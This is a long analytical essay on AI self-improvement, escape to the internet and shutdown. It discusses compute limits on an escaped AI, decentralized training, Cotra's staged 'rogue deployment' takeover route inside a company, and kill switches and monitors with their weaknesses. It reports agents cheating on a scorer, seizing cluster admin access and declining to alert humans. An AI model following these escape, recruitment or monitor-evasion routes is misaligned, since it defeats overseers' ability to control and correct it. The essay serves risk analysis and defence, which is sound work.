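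METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably contributed in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for the most important step, attributing the faster progress to AI.

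The blogger nostalgebraist suggests another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024: Anthropic may have got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which get extra training to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's scores did the same about a year later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI doing the research, since the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

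The wider index fits this explanation quite well. Epoch AI, which runs it, found that the best score from any company began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024, around when reasoning models and the training behind them were becoming important. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, and again credited reasoning models. The index clearly supports the view that AI progress can speed up, but most of its history provides little evidence about whether AI caused the acceleration.

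It is also getting harder to tell, because models now get nearly everything right on many older tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with tests of the skills most useful for AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that released models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos rather than a lasting change of pace, but thinks that scores from Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Those scores weaken the idea of a single jump, but not nostalgebraist's explanation, which also predicts a lasting change.

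Even if METR is right about the cause, a doubling of pace would not prove that p exceeds q. Suppose p is 0.3 and q is 0.5, so growth on fixed hardware would slow down. If AI then multiplied research effort by ten, the pace of progress would still double, because 10^0.3 is about 2. Both sides should expect a speed-up while AI takes over more of the research. METR's result is therefore strong evidence against the view that AI can't usefully help to build AI, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion.

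METR found no obvious obstacle that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This counts against the bottleneck argument that Amdahl's law will soon impose a low limit. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, and the material Anthropic removed included the details of possible bottlenecks.

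### Better algorithms or more chips

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in AI ability in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best available, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outsiders had usually estimated. In the discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that this claim covers only "most" of the models, so the very strongest may have used more.

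Kaplan's account favours the fast side on an important point, because it suggests that better software alone can improve models a great deal. If progress had come mainly from larger training runs, an AI on fixed hardware would soon stop improving, however good its ideas were. The account also implies a faster growth rate for A, which raises the estimate of r.

It does not show that the ideas took little computing power to find. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and the count of operations used to train a finished model excludes the many experiments that went into its design. Anthropic made these discoveries while its supply of chips was growing very quickly. If the experiments needed that growth, the same researchers with a fixed supply would have made slower progress, as the bottleneck argument predicts.

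### Forecasts of an explosion in 2027

METR's result persuaded some of the best-known forecasters to expect a takeoff sooner. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate that AI had progressed at 1.7 times its historical rate, which put the speed-up five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

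They now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as when a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If both happened by those dates, the takeoff would be fast, or close to it.

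The group used several methods to reach dates in 2027 or soon after. If the recent pace continues without further acceleration, the date is July or September 2027, depending on whether they allow for uncertainty in the settings. Extrapolating from the productivity gains reported by staff gives mid-2028. The group's detailed model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic and would be wrong together if its recent progress had another cause.

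The group's record also suggests wide margins of error. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent. Their model then erred in the other direction. In August, even its fastest settings gave less than a 4 per cent chance of the speed-up that they now believe had happened by November. They admit that they could not reach firm conclusions about why the model failed.

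A more decisive test would be to hold the supply of chips fixed and see whether progress keeps speeding up, but no leading company has done this for long enough to find out. Davidson proposes a less demanding test: companies would train their newest algorithms with the previous year's amount of computing power and publish the results. Outsiders could then estimate r without the distortion from larger training runs. In October, METR saw some of Anthropic's figures on algorithmic progress, but Anthropic did not allow it to publish them.

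## What an internet connection adds to the growth of capability

In *Hard Takeoff*, the connection itself makes the AI improve faster. Whether that could happen depends on what the AI already had. A model at a leading company already has the company's chips, engineers, private code and data, and usually some access to the web. To make it improve faster, the internet would have to supply something the company doesn't.

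### What the internet could supply

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the inputs whose shortage could slow AI research: human labour, data, and computing power for experiments and for training and running models. An AI with an internet connection could get some of each.

Knowledge is probably one of the smallest gains from an internet connection, though it is the most obvious. Developers train their models on much of the public web, so a general AI would already know most of what it could read there. The leading companies' secret algorithms would help it more, and it could steal them by breaking into a rival's systems. This would help a model from a weaker company much more than one from the leader. Researchers disagree about whether a lack of good data will hold models back at all, since better algorithms may let a model learn more from the same data.

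An internet connection gives a model information from after its training ended, such as new papers, current software manuals and newly published security flaws. This helps a great deal with hacking, but in research it mostly saves time, because reading about other people's experiments doesn't replace running new ones. The information can also mislead. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview with one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, the agents found a working way to cheat on their test within four hours. A published paper then convinced them that the scorer would catch it, and they spent five days trying to get around a check OpenAI had never installed.

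An escaped AI with money could hire freelancers to do the parts of AI research it did badly, but they would be a poor substitute for its developer's researchers, who include some of the best in the world and know its code. If it escaped before AI could do all of the research itself, it would lose those researchers' help. After that point, hired researchers would add little.

An AI with internet access could also pay to use other AI models. They would be cheap assistants, but if the AI were the most capable in existence, they would all be weaker than it. A weaker AI could gain much more by consulting a stronger one, though its owner could presumably do the same without the AI escaping.

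That leaves computing power.

### A model of research speed

Suppose research speed is proportional to computing power raised to the power a. An AI with a fraction s of a lab's computing power, but otherwise identical to the lab's AI, then does research at s^a times the lab's speed. It would reach half the lab's speed with half the computing power if a is 1, or with a quarter of it if a is 0.5.

The table applies this to the earlier guesses about how many chips an escaped AI could hold, compared with how many OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

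| Case | Share of the lab's computing power | Speed if a = 1 | Speed if a = 0.5 | Speed if a = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.023% | 0.023% | 1.5% | 8% |
| Middle | 1% | 1% | 10% | 25% |
| High | 6% | 6% | 24% | 43% |

In the middle case, research that takes the lab a year would take the escaped AI 100 years, ten years or four years, depending on a. This slightly understates the escaped AI's relative speed, because a lab also uses its chips to serve customers. If only half of the lab's chips did research and all of the escaped AI's did, the escaped AI would have 2 per cent as many research chips as the lab and would work at 14 per cent of the lab's speed when a is 0.5. But the escaped AI would also have to use some of its chips to earn its rent.

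By contrast, an open-weight model running on only 40 chips in an office would have 437 times as much computing power if it reached the middle case. Its research would go 21 times as fast if a is 0.5, and six times as fast if a is 0.3. So a connection could help a small, isolated AI improve much faster, but the AI would probably remain well behind the labs.

*Hard Takeoff* gives the example of a tenfold speed-up from 10,000 times as much computing power, which implies that a is 0.25. With an exponent that low, an AI could lose most of its chips and still do research at a reasonable speed, but seizing more would not help it much. With a high exponent, extra chips would help a lot, but an AI that left a lab and had only 1 per cent as many chips would do research far more slowly. Either way, it is hard to see how the first general AI, if it came from a leading lab, would improve faster by leaving.

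The exception is an AI close to Yudkowsky's threshold for a chain reaction of self-improvement, but even that AI would need more chips than it had in the lab.

### What the evidence says about a

Nobody has measured *a*. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes it is 0.5 in a model of how regulators could slow AI development. History is a poor guide to its value because, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), some of the progress usually credited to better software may have come from, or depended on, companies' growing supply of chips.

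Some evidence points to a low value. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the training compute. However, a company close behind the leader can learn from the leader's results, which makes its own research look more efficient than it is. The Transformer may be a better example, since one H100 could repeat the largest training run in the original 2017 paper in less than a day. Researchers could also do more with few chips by learning to predict large-scale results from small experiments, or by choosing methods that need fewer experiments.

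Ideas as large as the Transformer are rare, though. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that companies often find improvements equivalent to 1.2 times as much computing power and only occasionally find a tenfold one. A 20 per cent gain is easy to mistake for noise in a small experiment and may disappear in a large model, so checking hundreds of such gains takes a lot of chips.

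There is also reason to expect the exponent a to rise as AI takes over the research. In a lab with human researchers, losing chips reduces the number of experiments but not the number of researchers. Once AI does the research, losing chips reduces both. Suppose that labour and experiments matter equally, and that the growth model's exponent for returns to effort, p, is 0.6. If the researchers are people, cutting the chips to 1 per cent cuts effort to 10 per cent and speed to 25 per cent. If the researchers are AI, as they would be after an escape, the same cut reduces effort to 1 per cent and speed to 6 per cent. The exponent a therefore doubles from 0.3 to 0.6.

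The exponent may not even be constant. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through an equation in which thinking can only partly replace computing power. With the paper's settings, an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers on today's chips would speed up progress by at most a factor of about 30. If halving both inputs also halves progress, as is usual in equations of this kind, the limit falls in proportion to the number of chips. An AI with 1 per cent of the chips could never exceed about 30 per cent of the lab's original pace, however clever it became. The data in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* are too limited to show whether research works like this.

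A value of about 0.5 seems a reasonable guess, but 0.3 and 0.8 are both possible. The wide range matters less than it might because, even at 0.3, the escaped AI in the middle case would have only a quarter of the lab's speed.

### Training a large model on scattered machines

In the model, a chip is equally useful wherever it is. This is roughly true for small experiments but not for a large training run, because thousands of chips have to work on the same set of weights.

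The simplest way to spread training over many sites is to give each one a complete copy of the model and different data. After each batch of data, every site calculates how it would change each weight. The sites then exchange and average their changes, which include one number for every weight in the model, before starting the next batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that each exchange would take about eight days for a model with 671 billion parameters and home connections that upload 60 megabits a second. The run would need about 235,000 exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years. Connections inside a data centre are thousands of times faster.

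Engineers have found several ways to reduce the traffic. In one method, DiLoCo, each site works through many batches before it exchanges anything. Its designers found that sites could process as many as 500 batches between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. But the loss grows with the number of sites, because their copies of the model diverge. Epoch AI, extrapolating from small experiments, suggests that a run over 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing power as an ordinary one.

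Sites can also send less each time. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each site sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, using 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 for its position. That takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The site keeps the changes it doesn't send and adds them to later rounds. If sites also exchanged changes only once every 30 batches, the 5,000 years of sending would shrink to a little over one year.

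These methods still require each site to have enough memory for the whole model. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) instead gave each machine a few of the model's layers and passed compressed results from one machine to the next, so people with ordinary gaming GPUs could take part. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the training run, which was 63 per cent as efficient as training in a data centre.

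| Training run over the internet | Published | Parameters | Approximate operations | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 112 H100s at 14 sites |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 5 × 10^23 | Up to 20 sites, most with eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B (the *Agora* run) | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 3 × 10^22 | 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs |

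Covenant-72B performs about as well on standard tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre in 2023. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth as much computing power as the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. The gap is at most about 200-fold for the Claude models that took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

The gap has been closing. According to the same analysis, internet training runs grew about 20-fold a year from 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest runs of any kind. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, mainly because volunteers and small companies are unlikely to gather enough chips, and it doesn't expect internet runs to catch up this decade. Neither of the 2026 runs is larger than the range Epoch AI gave at the end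 of 2025.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a developer that hides a large training run from regulators by splitting it among small sites. Each site has at most the equivalent of 16 H100s and a connection of 100 megabits a second, and the run can last up to two years. With 625 sites, the resulting model is only as good as one from an ordinary run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations. With 2,880 sites and about 46,000 H100s in all, it matches an ordinary run of only 1.9 × 10^25 operations. Much of the computing is wasted, partly because the sites' limited memory forces the developer to train a model that is too small for the amount of computing used.

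An escaped AI in the middle case, with 17,500 H100s spread over sites like these, would fall between the two results. If the same chips were together in a modern data centre and each did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about five and a half months. The AI therefore has a strong reason to gather its chips in one place, but renting 17,500 connected chips requires a large contract and attracts attention.

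An escaped AI may not need to train from scratch, because it could start from its own weights. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever worked. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which machines can make separately. INTELLECT-2, a run of this kind on a 32-billion-parameter model, used more than 800 machines scattered over the internet. A larger model would be harder to train this way, since every machine needs fairly recent weights, and sending 2.8 terabytes of weights to one site takes about six hours at a gigabit per second. Even so, scattered chips could probably make an escaped AI better at particular tasks long before they could produce a much larger successor.

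### Staying inside the company

An AI that stayed in its developer's data centre would avoid most of these difficulties. In August 2026, after helping to investigate the Hugging Face attack, Ajeya Cotra of METR argued that this is the likelier way for AI agents to take over. The argument has five stages:

1. A group of agents gains the ability to start other agents on the company's computers without any person having launched them or knowing about them. Cotra calls this a "rogue deployment" and imagines 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 agents.
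2. The group compromises the systems that should detect and remove it.
3. The company goes on training more capable models, perhaps every few weeks. The group recruits them, or interferes with their training so that they favour it.
4. The company hands over more of its research and operations to AI. The group gradually comes to control how the company develops its future models.
5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those models, which makes it possible for the group to seize power by force.

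Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* quotes Cotra as writing that the leading agents "will likely be capable of establishing such a rogue deployment in six months". Cotra's forecast is that agents will be able to complete the first stage by about February 2027, not that they will have taken over by then.

The group would need few chips. If 50 agents share one copy of a Kimi-sized model, 10,000 agents need 200 copies, or 8,000 H100s. That is about 0.5 per cent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and less than half of the escaped AI's supply in the middle case. The group would do research slowly on its own, but it wouldn't need to do much because the company would supply the experiments, training runs and staff. The group would "hitch a ride on the intelligence explosion", as Cotra put it on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

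Agents could complete the first four stages over the company's internal network if they had or could obtain an employee's level of access, so the growth in this argument does not come from the internet.

In July, OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters, which is a large step towards the first stage. But they were so conspicuous afterwards that the company's security staff noticed and shut them down quickly. Cotra replies that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and hardly thought about people, and that the same models might have been much more careful if they had expected people to check their work. This is plausible, because the models understand people well in other settings, but no experiment has tested it, since OpenAI has withdrawn the main model involved.

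The third stage requires a new model to join the group rather than ignore or report it, and the new model might have different goals. In July, hardly any agents considered alerting a person, and none did, which suggests that recruitment can be easy among agents with similar training and tasks. A later model also found and built on the earlier agents' work. But all of them wanted help with the same kind of test. Keeping a shared purpose through several generations of models, while the company keeps changing how it trains them, is much harder.

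Cotra accepts that much depends on the company's security, which outsiders can't judge well, and says that a dramatic improvement could change the forecast. The effect of slower progress is also uncertain. It would give people more chances to notice something wrong, as Cotra grants, but a group that had survived the first months might be better hidden by then. The last stage of the argument is the least specific and may be the most difficult, since an AI that controlled one company's models would still have to turn that into control over governments with other suppliers.

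### The two routes compared

| | Escaping to the internet | Staying inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | About 1% of the lab's in the middle case, rented or stolen and mostly scattered | Perhaps 0.5% or less for the group itself, but the company's whole supply goes into the models it tries to influence |
| Exposure to discovery | Cloud companies, payment firms and victims each see a small part | One company could see nearly everything, if its records are reliable and somebody examines them |
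| Speed | Roughly 1% to 25% of the lab's research speed in the middle case | Close to the lab's full speed, but only if the group can shape the new models |

The inside route is faster but riskier for the AI at the start, because the company can search all its own machines and stop them without asking anyone. An escaped AI can lose a hundred accounts and keep running on the rest. The company loses some of this advantage as it relies more on AI to read its records. Cotra's team depended heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the July transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

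Agents could also operate both inside and outside a company. Cotra suggests that agents inside might place copies of themselves outside, or instruct open-weight models running elsewhere to help them. The outside copies could survive a shutdown at the company and later help the agents get back in. New models would still come from the company's data centres.

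## Keeping an AI off the internet, and shutting it down once it has spread

The simplest way to stop an AI from spreading over the internet is never to connect it. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered an extreme version, in which researchers build the AI inside a simulated world and let nothing out. He concluded that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless" (quoted in *On Controllability of AI*, 2020). People must at least observe the AI to get any use out of it, and whatever they observe has already left the simulation and affected them.

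The observers can also let the AI out. If it can talk to them, it might describe the diseases it could cure once free. Even if it can't, an AI that has read enough human writing could work out what behavior would make them want to release it. Chalmers therefore thought that a sealed system would also have to keep out information about people. Today's models don't meet this condition, because developers train them on much of the public web.

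This pessimism applies mainly to AI far beyond human ability. Chalmers thought isolation would probably work for a while with earlier, weaker systems and give people time to study them. The first general AI would be one of these weaker systems unless it had already improved a great deal inside the laboratory.

Leaking information is also much easier than getting a model's weights out. Suppose the only way out of a building is a text channel that carries one kilobyte a second, which is far more than anyone could read. Sending the 2.8 terabytes of Kimi K3.1 Pro through it would take about 89 years. The AI could not quietly send itself out this way, though it could still persuade somebody to carry out a hard drive.

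The larger difficulty is that a developer normally has to connect a model to the internet to make money from it. Companies sell AI as a connected service, and customers pay for agents that can read their files, change their code and buy things for them. A developer can keep a model disconnected during training and testing, but this mostly gives it time to run tests, so isolation helps only if the tests can reveal what the model would do once connected.

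### A proof that containment is impossible

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) that containment fails in principle. They prove that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether running that program will harm people.

The proof relies on the halting problem, which is the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing showed that no program can do this correctly in every case. If a perfect tester existed, somebody could write a program that runs the tester on the program's own code and then does the opposite of the result. It would run for ever if the result was "stops" and stop if the result was "runs for ever", so the tester would be wrong about it.

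The proof about harm has five steps:

1. Suppose that a program called Harm can always tell whether a program will hurt people when it runs on a particular input.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. T runs in isolation and hurts nobody, so HaltHarm does harm if T stops on I, and otherwise does none.
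4. Harm's answer about HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T stops on I.
5. No program can reveal that for every T and I, so Harm cannot exist.

This argument doesn't depend on the program being intelligent. HaltHarm could be a few lines long, and T could be a search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture. To determine whether HaltHarm was dangerous, the checker would have to determine whether the conjecture was true. The same reasoning shows that no program can always determine whether another will delete your files, yet people still protect their files quite well.

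They can do this because a checker doesn't have to be right every time. It can approve the programs it can prove harmless and block everything else. It would then block some harmless programs, but never let a harmful one through. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this solution by defining a system as containable only if the controls stop its harmful actions and allow all the others. Physical isolation also fails their definition, because a computer with no network connection blocks harmless and harmful messages alike, without anyone having to tell them apart.

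Designers can also build a particular system so that people can check it. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that a neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation. If its input also has a fixed size, a checker could in principle try every input. This is impossible in practice, because even a 300-bit input, about 37 characters of text, has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues suggest instead that a second program check each output as it is produced and replace any bad one with a harmless default. An agent that runs in a loop would also need a step limit, because otherwise it might never finish.

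The judging program would have to recognise a harmful output, which is very hard when the output is a piece of advice or a thousand lines of code. Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that formal verification, which checks software mathematically, works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. An AI that had to help with epidemics or poverty could not do so under such restrictions. This is a fair account of how hard verification is, but the argument is practical and would be just as strong without the theorem.

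### What developers can switch off

OpenAI changed its containment considerably after its agents broke out in July 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring software detects that a model has reached the internet. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning. It described a full safety case, like those used in aviation, as a goal.

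The company also built a central system to track and stop the models running on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system fails, so an AI could not keep running by crashing it.

A large model needs much longer than 35 seconds to copy itself. At one gigabit per second, an AI could send about 4.4 gigabytes in that time, or 0.16 per cent of a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to act. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that when OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert, staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. In half an hour the same connection could carry 225 gigabytes, about 8 per cent of the model, and one ten times faster could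 carry most of it. Limiting outgoing data would therefore add a lot of protection.

The halt is useless without an alert. OpenAI told Axios that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic published less reassuring results for an earlier monitoring system of its own, which it tested by running 40 simulated attacks ten times each. The system missed 20 of them every time and caught only eight every time. METR then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Cotra's "rogue deployment" would be especially hard to halt, because the agents would be running as jobs that nobody knew about.

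Control Room also works only on OpenAI's own research infrastructure. It would have been enough in July, because the models that sent commands to Hugging Face were still running at OpenAI. If a copy of the weights were running on a rented server in another country, OpenAI would have to persuade the host or the authorities there to stop it. Commercial products have a similar limit. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the login details an agent needs, but only for accounts the customer has put under the product's control.

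### Three drastic ways to stop an AI that has spread

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do if an AI had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. Vermeer, a scientist at the policy research organisation RAND, looked for measures that one country could take quickly and that would work everywhere. He examined a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and specialised AI.

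A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. At its peak of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would put 500 volts across a wire one centimetre long. But the pulse from one explosion would exceed three quarters of that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would need pauses of unknown length between them while the atmosphere recovered.

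The pulse would probably do more damage to the power grid than to the AI, because long cables pick up more energy than short ones. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the field inside about tenfold, and large computing centres may well have similar shielding. Cutting off the AI's electricity would help, but people would also lose theirs, along with much of the equipment they needed to fight back. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that the option is viable.

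Shutting down the internet would not require weapons. Networks find one another by announcing which addresses they can reach. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, so the US government could not simply order them to do it.

The domain name system, which turns web addresses into the numbers that computers use, is easier to attack. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. If all twelve stopped, most lookups would fail after about a day, once the copies stored elsewhere had expired. But an AI could keep its own list of the numbers, so it wouldn't need the lookups.

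Governments could also disconnect the physical network. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. Satellites and the private links of large companies would still carry some traffic.

A partial shutdown would hinder an AI's large transfers and distributed training much more than its short messages. If the best remaining connection carried 100 megabits per second, sending a model the size of Kimi would take two and a half days, and training across many sites would become nearly impossible. Short messages between existing copies would still arrive almost at once. The shutdown would also cut connections that banks, hospitals and emergency services depend on, and the people hunting for the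 AI would have to coordinate without the internet.

Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI against the escaped one. One kind, "digital vermin", would copy itself onto the same machines and use up their computing power. The other, "hunter/killer" AI, would find and delete the escaped AI's copies. Either kind would have to break into computers and adapt as well as its opponent, which might make it hard to control. But hunter/killer AI would have an important advantage, because its owners could run it openly in large data centres while the escaped AI had to rent or steal its chips. In the middle case estimated earlier, the escaped AI had about 1 per cent of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, so one cooperative company could give the defenders about a hundred times as much.

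Vermeer finds this option more promising than the other two, though highly speculative. He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable and that prevention is therefore essential. That conclusion applies to an extreme opponent, an AI that could survive without people to maintain its hardware. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which might be enough against an AI that still depended on rented chips.

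After a successful shutdown, people would still have to remove the AI. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, from threat neutralisation, which removes it. If people reconnected the networks before removing the AI, it could operate freely again. An AI that expected a shutdown might leave dormant copies on many devices, so searching for them could take much longer than the shutdown.

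### How officials might respond

RAND also ran an exercise to see how a government might choose among such measures. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs with 50 players in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were researchers. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president.

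The exercise began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, which killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. The agents had no known motive and did not communicate.

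Much of the discussion was about whom to blame. The players wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China had attacked, but to work with China to lock down networks if an AI had acted on its own. They could not do both, and waiting for proof would give an AI time to spread. They found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

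The players also did not know which systems the government could shut down separately, or how to get the companies that ran them to cooperate quickly. In all four runs, they wished a private channel to China had existed before the crisis. In one run, players pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and internet systems they would need to organise a response.

Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the agents. But in the scenario they were given, the agents had already spread almost everywhere, so their view isn't independent evidence that an escaped AI would be unstoppable. The exercise is more informative about delays in responding, since even experienced people disagreed about what to do while the cause was uncertain.

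### Narrower measures

A large model can run only on accelerators, so authorities could stop it by finding the chips it was using, without switching off the whole internet or most ordinary computers. They would not have to find every copy at once, because the number of copies falls whenever they remove copies faster than new ones appear. This happens when the average copy survives for less than the doubling time divided by 0.69. The table applies this rule to doubling times from the earlier estimates of copying speed.

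| Case | Doubling time without removals | Average survival time below which the AI dies out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6's success rate in Palisade's test | 1 hour | 1.4 hours |
| Qwen3.5-122B's success rate in the same test | 3.6 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Small models on household devices, if they double every three days | 3 days | 4.3 days |
| One attempt in a thousand succeeds | 26 days | 38 days |

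If copies survived for an average of ten days, the median time companies take to detect a break-in, the AI would die out in the last case and keep growing in the other three. Defenders would probably find copies much faster once they knew what to look for, but the AI would also get better at hiding as its careless copies were removed.

Cloud companies are the most useful place to start, because five American companies own most of the world's AI chips. They can suspend a suspicious account without affecting other customers, although they often can't see what a customer is running. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that governments should require companies that host AI models to secure the systems they control. Such a rule would matter most for small hosts that do little to vet their customers.

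Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges could cut off the AI's money. In the middle case, the AI rents 12,500 H100 chips and has stolen another 5,000. If it could no longer pay, it would lose the rented chips as its leases ended and could then run about 125 copies instead of 440. Nobody can freeze Bitcoin itself, but exchanges can refuse coins that investigators have linked to the AI. Stricter checks would also delay or block payments by many innocent people.

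Chips in private buildings are harder to find. Governments could keep records of who buys AI chips and where they go, and manufacturers could add features that report a chip's location. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, went further in 2024 and proposed chips that would stop working without a valid licence. Axios notes that existing versions of this technology could not withstand a sophisticated attack, and that all countries with advanced chips would need to cooperate. Older chips would keep working without a licence. But if sales kept growing at their recent rate and every chip sold from the start of 2027 needed a licence, then by the end of that year licensed chips would account for about 60 per cent of all the AI computing power ever sold.

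Patching software flaws slows the spread and makes it harder for the AI to return to machines that people have cleaned. If an AI searches for targets at random and rarely succeeds, halving the number of vulnerable machines roughly doubles its doubling time. Patching helps less against an AI that can find new flaws itself. OpenAI's policy paper describes the present as a "defender's window", when AI can help people find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that stronger defences would also work against an AI that obeyed a criminal or a hostile government.

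All these measures depend on cooperation between countries. A country could shut off every account and chip on its own territory while copies kept running elsewhere. If another government decided to shelter the AI, the remaining choices would be diplomatic or military.

### A worm that lasted for years

Failing to remove every copy is not always a disaster. The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers, although Microsoft had already published a fix for the flaw it exploited. Each day, the infected machines generated a list of internet addresses and checked them for new instructions. Security companies and internet registries worked together to register or block those addresses first, which cut most of the machines off from the worm's creators. The worm stayed on computers that nobody repaired, and about half a million still had it in 2019. It disrupted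 some networks but never caused the catastrophe many people had feared.

Conficker lasted so long because it used so little computing power that owners had little reason to notice it. A copy of a large AI would be easier to notice, because it would occupy dozens of expensive chips that somebody else wanted to use. It could also do more harm if it survived, since it would not need instructions from anyone. The small models that Zhou and Freeman tested would be harder to remove, because few people investigate why their television box has become slow.

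## Whether the first AI to get out would outrun its rivals

An escaped AI would exist alongside the company that built it, that company's competitors and governments that use AI. The last premise of the full argument is that none of them could match it, because its lead would be large enough for it to dominate the world. Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage, a term that covers both technological and other advantages, according to *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a summary of the relevant chapter.

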